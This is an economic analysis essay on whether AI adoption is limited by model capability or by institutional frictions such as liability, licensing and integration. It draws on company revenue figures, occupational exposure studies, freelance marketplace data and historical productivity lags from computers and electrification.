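If limited ability holds back spending, demand should jump when a better model comes out. Reports about individual companies mostly fit this prediction. Landymore reports that insiders largely blame OpenAI's flat revenue on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to a series of unpopular models, data retention problems on Fable, and strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between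 them as new releases change which model is best at a task.

Epoch's capabilities index places GPT-6.2 Astra among the leading models, yet OpenAI's existing customers did not spend more. Slow integration is a poor explanation, because they could switch to the model without rebuilding their systems. They may have found it less useful than its scores suggested. Forlini reports that one early tester hated parts of it and preferred Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, but was very impressed by how it operated a computer. Two months is a short period, though, and a good model can sell badly if a rival's is better or cheaper.

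None of these explanations comes from a controlled test, and some fit the dates badly. Mowshowitz lists Claude Opus 4.8 among the unpopular models, but it was on sale by June, and Anthropic's revenue grew 144% that quarter. Mowshowitz also says customers may use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons.

Switching between suppliers also shows which model customers prefer, not whether better models make them use more AI. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on AI and moves $400,000 of it to a new model. One supplier's revenue rises and another's falls, but the firm's total spending stays the same. If its total budget rose to $1.5 million within a month of the release, that would be much better evidence that the earlier models' ability had limited its use of AI. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter and OpenAI's rose about 50%, so demand grew overall, and OpenAI can't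 have grown mainly by taking business from Anthropic.

Anthropic's revenue run rate shows no clear jumps over the year, though there are too few figures to rule them out. It was $14 billion in February, $47 billion in late May and $65 billion in July, and Sacra estimates $80 billion for the end of October. Growth averaged roughly 40% a month from February to May, but only 6% or 7% a month from July to October. METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is about 21% growth a month. Revenue grew faster than that in the spring and more slowly in the autumn, so spending does not follow this benchmark closely over a few months.

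These figures also don't measure how much demand would grow if the model stayed the same. Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending ninefold in a year when it released several models. The increase must have come partly from better models and partly from customers finding more uses for the ones they had.

A shortage of computing power may have hidden both effects. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud companies would supply. When a company has more demand than it can serve, its revenue grows as new data centres open, and a surge of interest in a new model may not raise its sales until months later.

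## Whether adoption across occupations follows ability or institutions

An AI company's revenue combines customers in very different lines of work, so comparing occupations can show more about why people do or don't use AI. If ability limits adoption, people should use AI most in the occupations where it does the work best. If institutions limit adoption, use should differ even between occupations where models perform equally well.

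Suppose experts accept 60% of a model's code and 60% of its contract summaries, but programmers give it 30% of their tasks and lawyers give it 5%. Ability can't explain that difference, though it probably could if the experts accepted only 10% of the summaries. Testing whether adoption follows ability or institutions therefore requires separate measurements of use and ability for each occupation, and both are hard to get.

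### How researchers match AI use to occupations

Most researchers start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations. It also groups tasks into 2,087 broader work activities, such as writing program code. AI companies use a model to match each user conversation to a task, which then determines the occupation. A request to fix a bug therefore counts as programming even if the user isn't a programmer.

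People often use ChatGPT for tasks that belong to someone else's occupation. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyses more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Among messages specific to some occupation, 43.5% were about tasks from an occupation other than the user's. A shop owner who asks ChatGPT to review a contract adds to the total for legal work, so the data could show legal use growing even if lawyers were avoiding AI.

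These messages made up 16.8% of work-related messages, which implies that only about 39% of work-related messages were specific to any occupation. The rest could have come from almost any office, so they don't help to compare occupations.

### Tasks AI could do and tasks people use it for

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Anthropic compares two versions of it in a study of the labour market. The first, theoretical exposure, comes from ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues made in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

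Observed exposure counts only the feasible tasks that people often use Claude for at work. A task that Claude carries out with little human input gets full weight, and one that a person does together with Claude gets half. Anthropic then weights each task by the time it takes up in the job. For example, a bookkeeper might spend 40% of the week on work that Claude automates, 20% on work shared with Claude, and 40% on work that AI could speed up but nobody gives to Claude. If a language model alone could speed up all of this work, theoretical exposure is 100% and observed exposure is 50%. Lack of use accounts for 40 points of that gap, and the half weight for shared work accounts for the other 10.

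For computing and mathematics occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Observed exposure counts shared work at half weight, so Claude could be involved in up to 66% of this work, which would still leave a gap of at least 28 points. Some of the gap may be work that people give to other companies' models. The theoretical ratings also date from early 2023 and record what raters thought a model could do, which nobody checked by testing models on each task.

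Use roughly follows ability. About 97% of Claude use was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated feasible. Programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry workers had 67%, while 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none. The limits of what a chatbot can do are enough to explain why lifeguards don't use one for their work, without considering institutions. The difference between 94% and 33% within computing is harder to explain.

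Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge from past conversations whether it had succeeded at each task. The success rate fell as tasks got longer, and Anthropic used the rates to adjust its estimates of how much of each job Claude could do. Claude did well on large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. These estimates measure ability more directly than the 2023 ratings, but they rely on Claude's judgments of its own work and cover only tasks that people had chosen to give it.

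For the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 users on what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were mostly above observed exposure and below theoretical exposure. This suggests that people aren't using everything AI can do and that the theoretical ratings are too high. However, doing a task alone is a stricter standard than doubling the speed at which it gets done, so the answers would have been below theoretical exposure even if every rating were correct. The survey also over-represents people who use AI a lot.

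People with at least 15 years' experience estimated the share to be about ten points lower than people in their first year did. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgment and knowledge of the situation. Experienced workers may be better at spotting AI's mistakes, or they may have harder tasks.

OpenAI's data show ChatGPT use spreading to more kinds of work. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ten most common activities fell from 56.0% of work requests in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026, on average across 74 countries. Either people discovering new uses or better models could explain this change. The data exclude company accounts and the coding agent Codex. The category that includes programming fell from 11.7% to 6.7% of American work requests in a year,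 possibly because programmers moved to Codex.

### Tests drawn from real requests

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to test ability instead of relying on opinions about it. They searched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations and found at least 50 real requests for each of 143 work activities, about 7% of O*NET's list. Ten models answered the requests, and a language model judged whether each answer was better or worse than one from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

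The models ranked in much the same order whatever the work. Of the 37 activities where one model was clearly best, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, led in 35. Quality differed most between models in work that involved advising or instructing people, and least in checking things or keeping records. A firm that mainly wants help with records might therefore have gained little by choosing a better model from this group.

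The tests can't show which occupations AI is best at. Each score compares a model with o3-mini on one activity's requests, so a higher score in law than in nursing could mean that o3-mini was worse at law. The requests also came from people who already used chatbots and had probably stopped asking for things that never worked. To cover other kinds of work, Wan and colleagues had a model write artificial requests. Model rankings on these requests matched those on GDPval fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.67 (identical rankings would give 1).

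The estimates of economic value come from a language model playing a worker who breaks a task into steps and works out how many minutes a chatbot would save on each. In one programming example, outlining the algorithm and reviewing the existing code each take 45 minutes, and the chatbot saves 25 minutes on the outline but only 10 on the review. A coding agent that can open the files itself would probably save more time on the review. Nobody timed real workers, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

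By this method, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. The figure was 68.7% when a model rated tasks against a fixed list of AI abilities. For a restaurant host taking reservations, the fixed list implies a time saving of 80% to 100%, but the simulation puts it below 25%, partly because a standalone chatbot has no connection to the restaurant's waiting list.

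The simulation predicted savings of at least a quarter on 7,159 tasks, but 5,681 of them (79.4%) had little or no Claude use. One such task is calculating revenue and expenses as an online merchant. Wan and colleagues see this as the usual delay while firms develop the skills and procedures they need to use a general-purpose technology, meaning one with many uses.

Their numbers also give some support to the view that use follows ability. People used Claude for 21% of the tasks where the simulation predicted large savings, and for 539 of the remaining tasks. If the comparison covered nearly all of O*NET, those 539 are about 5% of the remaining tasks, so a task with a large predicted saving was roughly four times as likely to see use.

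The 79.4% probably overstates how much people neglect AI. A task counted as little used if it made up less than 0.0025% of work conversations on Claude's website and apps, which is about half the 0.0053% each task would get if conversations were spread evenly over all 18,796 tasks. A task that only a few thousand people do could easily miss the threshold even if all of them used Claude for it.

The estimates also partly measure institutional barriers rather than ability. Apart from limits such as physical work, the main obstacles in the simulation were privacy rules and companies' own software, which a chatbot can't access. Both lower a task's exposure score. If a model could summarise medical records perfectly but a hospital didn't let it see them, the task would be scored as one AI can't speed up. Comparing these scores with actual use would therefore miss some of the effect of institutions.

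### Why software doesn't settle the question

Computing occupations account for about 30% of Claude use but 4% of American jobs. This fits both explanations, as does heavy spending on programming. Models are strong at coding, but few laws restrict who can write a program, and a programmer can usually test a change before anyone depends on it.

AI companies also train their models heavily on coding. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematics and coding receive 39.7% of benchmarking effort, although the related occupations make up 3.5% of American jobs. Since software is easy to grade, lightly regulated and a main target of training, we can't tell from its high adoption which of these factors matters most. A useful comparison would hold one factor roughly constant while another changes.

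Institutions may be limiting adoption in pharmacy. Authorising prescription refills has the top theoretical rating of 1, compared with an average of 0.94 for computing and mathematics. Yet Anthropic had seen nobody use Claude for it, while observed exposure in computing was 33%. Anthropic thinks the rating is right and lists legal limits, software requirements and human checks among the possible reasons for such gaps. Institutional limits would produce this pattern, but this is only one task, and the rating measures only whether a model could speed it up, so a model might still get prescriptions wrong.

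People who bring pharmacists' tasks to Claude also seem to hand over very little of the work. In most fields, token use rises with pay. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. People may be asking quick questions about medicines and doing most of the work themselves, or these tasks may require only a quick question.

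Law has a similar problem to pharmacy. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests little of lawyers' daily work, and Anthropic counts representing clients in court as a task AI cannot do. Low use among lawyers could come from both AI's limited ability in court and confidentiality rules. A fair test would compare AI use on single tasks, such as summarising contracts, across firms with different rules about which documents lawyers can give a model.

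OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) helps separate what AI can do in 921 occupations from whether customers want a person or an institution needs someone to be accountable. Researchers could use such ratings to find jobs that AI is similarly able to do but that differ in either customer preference or the need for accountability.

Comparing firms in the same line of work also holds ability roughly constant. In the Copilot trial, use of the same product varied enormously between firms. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. This supports the institutional explanation, but Anthropic interviewed its own customers, and companies that found Claude useless had probably stopped paying for it.

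### Freelance work, where clients can switch quickly

A client who hires a freelancer for one job can use AI for the next without dismissing anyone or redesigning a department. If slow organisations were the main obstacle, AI should have spread much further in freelance work than in offices.

OpenAI and Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers, studied that marketplace in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026). OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelance contracts, so both benefit if people believe AI creates more freelance work. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare AI-related jobs with others of the same type posted in the same month.

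| | AI-related jobs compared with others |
|---|---|
| Budget for fixed-price jobs | about 52% higher |
| Posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of hourly jobs | about 41% more |

A client who paid 1.5% more per hour for 41% more hours would spend 43% more, so most of the extra money seems to pay for more work. But the two figures come from different sets of jobs, and they don't show that AI caused the difference, since clients who mention AI may already have had bigger projects. Still, these clients were buying many hours of human work, which they would have had little reason to do if a model could finish the job alone.

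SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of Upwork by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better one. This would be expected if AI had made freelancers' work more alike, which the trials where weaker workers gained most also suggest. The study's comparison leaves out clients who used AI and never posted a job.

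Other counts show larger falls. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), the data firm Vollna found that writing jobs on Upwork fell 32% in 2025, IT and networking jobs 27%, and translation jobs 20%. But jobs fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, so a weaker market may explain part of the decline. Translation jobs also fell least of these three, even though language models translate well. Clients may have moved much of that work to machines before 2025, and figures for 2025 alone would not include that earlier shift.

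Upwork told investors that AI had hit contracts of $500 or less especially hard. Huxiu's examples of such work include translating an ordinary document, designing a poster and writing product descriptions. A client can check most of these quickly and use the result at once. Larger projects have more parts that can go wrong, and models still failed most of the full projects on the Remote Labor Index. The decline in small contracts therefore fits the idea that adoption follows ability when switching is easy.

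Some clients appear to have switched to AI too soon. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) relays a Guardian report that listings for people to repair AI-made work had risen by 87%, and that freelancers complained of low pay for it. Each listing comes from a client who had the AI's output and decided it was not good enough to use, which slow adoption cannot explain. The percentage could reflect a small starting number.

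## Liability, regulation, integration and trust as causes of delay

Clients on Upwork can try AI on one job and go back to a person for the next. A bank or a hospital can't experiment so freely, and it may keep a capable model away from customers for years. People who expect slow adoption blame frictions, the obstacles that would remain even if the model's work were good enough. From outside, these look the same as obstacles caused by an unreliable model. If a bank won't let an agent move money because it fears lawsuits, it could be worried about the law or about how often the agent makes mistakes.

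Many of these cases can be sorted by asking whether the firm would deploy the model if its error rate fell to that of the people who do the work now and nothing else changed. If it would, the firm is waiting for a better model, and its refusal is evidence that the current one falls short, even when the objection comes from the legal department. If it still wouldn't, the obstacle is a friction such as liability or regulation.

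### Liability for errors

Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that banks are holding back AI projects because they fear hacks or having to pay when a rogue agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that companies that might be liable are "just stopping the activity". AlixPartners sells advice on adopting AI, so Hornby has some interest in stressing how hard adoption is.

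The figures below are invented, but they show how the question works for such a bank.

| | Labour or computing cost | Chance of a costly error | Loss per error | Total cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $4.00 | 0.2% | $500 | $5.00 |
| Agent today | $0.50 | 1% | $1,500 | $15.50 |
| Agent with the human error rate | $0.50 | 0.2% | $1,500 | $3.50 |
| Agent today, if its errors cost no more than a person's | $0.50 | 1% | $500 | $5.50 |

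The bank is right to refuse today's agent. It would switch if the agent made errors as rarely as a person, even though each error would still cost three times as much as a person's. A legal change that only reduced the loss per error would not quite be enough. The bank is therefore waiting for a more reliable agent, though its lawyers may talk only about liability. If each of the agent's errors cost $3,000, the total at the human error rate would be $6.50, and liability would be a true friction.

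Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the people and companies who use AI agents should be responsible for them, and should not owe customers less care because software has replaced an employee. Under that rule, an agent's errors need not cost more than a person's, but fault may be harder to trace in practice. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that agents can copy, split and merge, so a court would first have to establish which AI caused the harm. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does. A bank therefore can't easily predict how much of a loss it could recover from its suppliers.

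Lawmakers have done little to reduce the uncertainty about liability. The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to AIhub. Firms can settle part of the matter themselves by making clear who is responsible internally. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recommends giving every AI system one documented human owner who is accountable for its failures. However, an owner who checks everything the system does may use up the time it saves.

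### Licensing and sector rules

Some rules require a qualified person however good the software is. American hospitals, for instance, need a doctor to sign a radiology report. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

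Fewer errors would not by themselves remove a licensing rule, although they would give lawmakers a reason to relax it. The Mayo case shows that a hospital can adopt AI heavily without employing fewer specialists, but licensing may not be the reason. Many radiology tools look for only one kind of abnormality, so a person still has to interpret the rest of the scan, and hospitals may also be ordering more scans.

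Rules can delay use even before they take effect. AIhub reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU law, has pushed meaningful enforcement of the EU's AI Act back to 2027 or 2028. A firm that wants to screen job applicants with AI, a use the act treats as high-risk, might wait for the final requirements before buying anything, or it might use the extra time to go ahead. If use in high-risk fields grew no faster during the postponement than in fields the act barely touches, the act was probably not the main obstacle.

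### Company data, old software and security

An agent can't do much in a firm until somebody gives it access to the firm's systems. Anthropic's Amodei told Patel that customers have to change security permissions before a new tool works, and that executives may have to justify spending $50 million and plan how to roll the tool out to 3,000 developers. He also said that many large firms were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code, and were buying it faster than they had bought plain access to Anthropic's models. If so, the length of a review depends partly on how much the buyer expects to gain, and a better product shortens it, though the firm would still have to decide which customer records the agent may open.

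Firms can also add security checks after failures. The investor Tunguz writes on his blog that Amazon had four incidents of its most serious kind in one week, and that its AI coding assistant contributed to at least one major failure. Amazon responded with a 90-day "safety reset" that made review by a second person mandatory. If an agent saves a programmer an hour but two reviewers each spend half an hour on the result, the firm saves no time. Amazon added the checks after it had adopted the tool, so this delay looks like a response to unreliability. However, human programmers also cause outages, and without their failure rate it is hard to say how much worse the AI was.

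A model may already be as reliable as a person without the firm knowing it. Suppose people make a costly error in 0.2% of cases. To be 95% confident that a model does no worse, a firm would need to see it handle about 1,500 cases in a row without such an error. An office with 20 cases a day would need 75 working days to see that many, and the developer might replace the model soon afterwards. A better model would not remove this delay, but firms could reduce it by sharing trustworthy tests.

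Deliberate attacks make it harder to compare AI agents with human workers. Error rates from ordinary cases don't cover these attacks, and a hacker who finds an instruction that fools one copy of a model can try it on all the others. A bank could therefore reasonably refuse an agent even if it makes fewer everyday mistakes than the bank's staff.

### The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail

The most widely repeated statistic about failed AI projects comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. It spread through a Fortune (2025) story, which reported that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth and that the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Many people shortened this to "95% of pilots fail".

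The research was smaller than the story implied. Fortune reported 150 interviews with leaders, a survey of 350 employees and 300 public deployments. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025) describes a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, 52 interviews, and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, all between January and June 2025. The conference attendees were not a random sample. Even if the interviews had covered 52 randomly chosen companies and three had succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

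The definition of success matters more than the sample. If an assistant saves each of a firm's 40 lawyers two hours a week, but the firm keeps the same staff and fees, its revenue and profit will not change. The research also lasted only six months, while large firms in the report took about nine months to go from a pilot to full use. Mid-sized firms took 90 days. Both groups could buy the same models, so the difference suggests that size slows integration, though large firms may also attempt harder projects.

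Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) notes that NANDA develops protocols for networks of AI agents, so it might benefit from a finding that current methods don't work. Fortune saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results. The MIT report attributes the failures to generic tools that don't learn from or adapt to a firm's way of working. That explanation is closer to Patel's complaint about learning on the job than to diffusion lag, so even an accurate 95% figure would not show that firms are slow to use good products.

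### Staff, managers and the design of jobs

Another finding in the same report fits diffusion lag better. Workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without approval, while only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions, according to Fortune (2025). One employee might be enough to put a company in the 90%, so the figure doesn't measure how much work employees did this way. But the gap between the two figures suggests that many firms are slow to buy tools their staff already find useful.

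Peck reports that Anthropic told investors that "the natural resistance to change within organizations" is an obstacle to its growth. As a seller, Anthropic has a reason to prefer that explanation to a shortcoming in its product. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, also blames users, arguing that Claude Code is easy to install but that it is hard to persuade people to try it. It predicts that most of today's white-collar computer tasks would become automated within about ten years even if AI companies stopped releasing models. Its author claims a personal speed-up of over 500% from AI, and may overestimate how much other people gain.

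Better models would reduce some kinds of resistance and increase others. An accountant who avoids AI because she has to correct its drafts would probably use it once the drafts were right. A manager who fears losing half his department has more reason to object as the model improves. An executive recruiter told Peck that some companies are replacing 20% to 30% of their senior leaders because they can't adapt to AI. Recruiters earn money from such replacements, and the claim comes with no data.

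Even willing firms may have to reorganise before they gain much. Peck attended a dinner for human resources executives, one of whom had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Others thought whole workflows might need redesigning. Brian Elliott of the consultancy Charter, which hosted the dinner, said AI had made it faster to write code but not to work out what to do with it. If so, a better coding model would speed up a step that no longer holds up the work.

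The most quoted survey on this subject comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells help with reorganisation. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (Gordon, 2026), a commentary presenting the views of Ming Lu of the investment firm KKR, cites the 2026 edition. It reports that 88% of organisations use AI in at least one function, but only 6% are "high performers", meaning that AI affects their operating profit by more than 5%. Only 21% of adopters have redesigned workflows from end to end, and high performers are three times as likely to have done so. The commentary gives no sample size, though the 2025 edition had 1,993 participants in 105 countries. It also opens by giving the same 88% as the share of finance chiefs who see little effect on profits, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers.

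If the survey figures are taken at face value, a little over half of high performers had redesigned their workflows, compared with just under a fifth of other adopters. But high performers are so rare that they would make up only about one in six of the firms that had redesigned. The rest had reorganised without reaching the profit threshold. They may need more time, or their models may not be good enough. The survey also can't show that redesign caused the high performers' success, since profitable, well-run firms find it easier to reorganise.

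Firms may also choose not to redesign their workflows. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) suggests that, when workflows are only partly rebuilt, companies may prefer partial automation to broad investment in new skills. It warns that early gains could be one-time improvements concentrated among the first adopters. For example, a firm that has already cut the time it spends on email can't make the same saving again next year.

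### Byrnes's argument from newcomers

Patel's case that slow adoption is an excuse relies on Steven Byrnes's comparison of a capable AI with skilled immigrants, who, in the words Patel quotes, "manage to integrate into the economy immediately". In an earlier version of the argument, a 2024 comment on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, Byrnes said that people who compare AI with earlier technologies will expect integration to take decades, while those who compare it with educated, enterprising immigrants will expect years, months or even weeks, because immigrants look for opportunities themselves.

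In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes is describing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. He stresses that it doesn't exist yet. Patel argues in reverse that because AGI would spread quickly and today's models haven't, they are not AGI. Amodei and many others who believe in diffusion lag already accept that today's models are not AGI, but still think firms could get more from them.

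A reader who replied to Patel argued that, without Claude Code and similar tools, Patel could have concluded that the best models were useless for programming, when nobody had yet built the right scaffold. Other fields may still lack such tools. The same reader thought Claude Code would be useless as an autonomous employee, and argued that adoption can be slow when agents are capable but less reliable than people. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their work on agents, call this the "capability-reliability gap".

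Other replies question how quickly immigrants integrate. A commenter on *Big tech transitions are slow* objected that very few immigrants are soon running an important desk at a big bank, and that many get by on odd jobs. Licensing rules may also require a very able immigrant surgeon to pass exams and repeat years of training before operating, for reasons that have little to do with skill. An equally able AI could face the same delay.

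Unlike models, newcomers who do start quickly can sign contracts in their own name, be sued, and lose a professional licence. They also have qualifications and former employers who will vouch for them. An opinion essay in Undark (2026) argues that an AI agent can simulate regret but can't truly bear a sanction or repair the damage it does. Employers already pay for many of their employees' mistakes, so the financial difference between using a model and employing a person is smaller than it seems. But the threat of dismissal gives employees a reason to be careful, and a firm can't deter a model this way.

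Patel points out that a firm can copy a model it has already vetted, which partly makes up for the lack of references. But any fault the vetting missed will be in every copy, while one bad hire does limited damage. The firm also has to test the model again each time the developer replaces it, whereas a person's references stay relevant for years.

Newcomers also step into jobs that firms designed for people, which helps explain why models that can do only part of a job spread slowly. This doesn't answer Byrnes's argument, because an AI as capable as a person could fill the same jobs.

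The deeper disagreement is about who does the work of integration. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that even general-purpose AI would need many complementary innovations before it could spread through industries. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, compares AI to Star Trek technology that has landed in the backyard, and says people have to work out how to combine it with everything else they do. A reply to *Big tech transitions are slow* treats integration as skilled engineering work that a sufficiently capable AI could do itself. Such an AI could rewrite a bank's old software in days, but someone else would still have to grant it a licence and approve its access to customers' accounts.

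People can switch very quickly when they don't need anyone's approval. Another commenter, who runs the website Gwern.net, had been asking artists about decorated initial letters for its pages, which could have cost thousands of dollars and taken months of discussion. When image generators became good enough, he gave up on the artists the same night. He didn't have to protect customers or persuade colleagues, so only the quality of the images had held him back.

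## How long earlier technologies took to raise productivity

Economies change far more slowly than individuals, and have often taken decades to gain much from a new technology. Economists often cite the computer as an example. The economist Robert Solow wrote in *We'd better watch out* (New York Times Book Review, 1987) that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This puzzle became known as the Solow paradox.

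US output per hour grew 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) reports that growth recovered to 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at that rate, compared with 58 years at 1.2%. This recovery is a large part of why economists take the idea of a lag seriously. But it lasted only about a decade before growth fell to 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, and the economist Robert Gordon considers it a one-off.

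The paradox may also have been smaller than Solow's remark suggests. One explanation reviewed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) is that computers were a small share of the capital stock. They reached about 5% of business equipment only in the late 1980s, double their share ten years earlier. Individual firms also needed time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which the productivity gains associated with a firm's IT spending peaked after about seven years. Firms that installed large planning systems almost always spent several times as much on redesigning work and training staff as on the hardware and software.

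### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David argued that the same thing had happened when factories adopted electricity. In a 19th-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. As *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes, machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work went in. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

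American manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first, most replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s, some began to divide their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. A few went further and gave every machine its own motor, which was called unit drive. Owners could then place machines in the order the work was done and build lighter, single-storey buildings, since the roof no longer had to carry heavy shafts. They could also rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

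Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories in 1899, and 25% in 1909. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster.

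Fuel savings, the obvious measure for comparing electric motors with steam engines, greatly understated the motors' benefits. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total. Manufacturers who adopted electric drive often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, but even a much smaller increase in output would have been worth more than the savings on coal.

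The delay had more to do with costs than with slow-witted managers. It was usually not worth scrapping a steam-powered factory that still worked, and cheap electricity from central power stations became widely available only after about 1914 to 1917. In the 1920s, when investment was strong, many firms built new factories and could design them around motors.

David and Wright think that electrification and a change in the labor market together produced the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s American industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and worked harder to keep them. Britain electrified its factories too, but productivity growth in manufacturing improved much less than in the United States, rising from 0.6% a year before the First World War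 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. Similar motors therefore led to very different gains, depending on what else was happening in the country.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms that reorganise around a new technology spend money on developing new procedures, which official statistics mostly fail to count. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this omission distorts measured productivity. While staff are designing the procedures and learning to use them, they produce fewer goods. The procedures are an asset, but the statistics don't count them as output, so the firm looks less productive than it is. Later the procedures help to produce goods, but the statistics don't count them as an input either, so the firm looks more productive than it is.

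Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For three years, it moves some of them from making goods to reorganising the firm. Each worker-year of reorganisation creates one unit of unmeasured assets, which adds 0.2 units of goods every year from then on.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Extra goods from earlier reorganisation | Measured output | Output including new assets |
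|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 2 | 92 | 102 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 4 | 99 | 104 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 | 105 |

Measured productivity falls 10% in the first year. It then grows 7.6% in year 3 and 6.1% in year 4, even though the firm never becomes more efficient in the economists' sense. The five extra units in year 4 come from 25 units of assets that the firm built earlier, and it gave up 19 units of goods to build them. It needs nearly four years at the higher level of output to make up that loss.

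For growth rates across an economy, the error is

measured growth − true growth = s_K × g_K − s_I × g_I

Here s_K is the share of output that the hidden assets earn, and g_K is the growth rate of their stock. The share of output spent on building new ones is s_I, and g_I is the growth rate of that spending. If firms spend 2% of output on hidden assets and raise that spending by 40% a year, while existing assets earn 1% of output and grow 20% a year, measured growth is 0.6 percentage points too low. If the spending later levels off while the assets earn 5% of output and grow 6% a year, measured growth is 0.3 points too high.

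Nobody records these assets, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate them from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets would cost to replace, the method counts part of the excess as unrecorded assets. This works only if investors value companies correctly. If they overpaid for AI companies because they believed inflated benchmark scores, the method would count part of the overpayment as valuable know-how, and benchmark overstatement would look like a J-curve.

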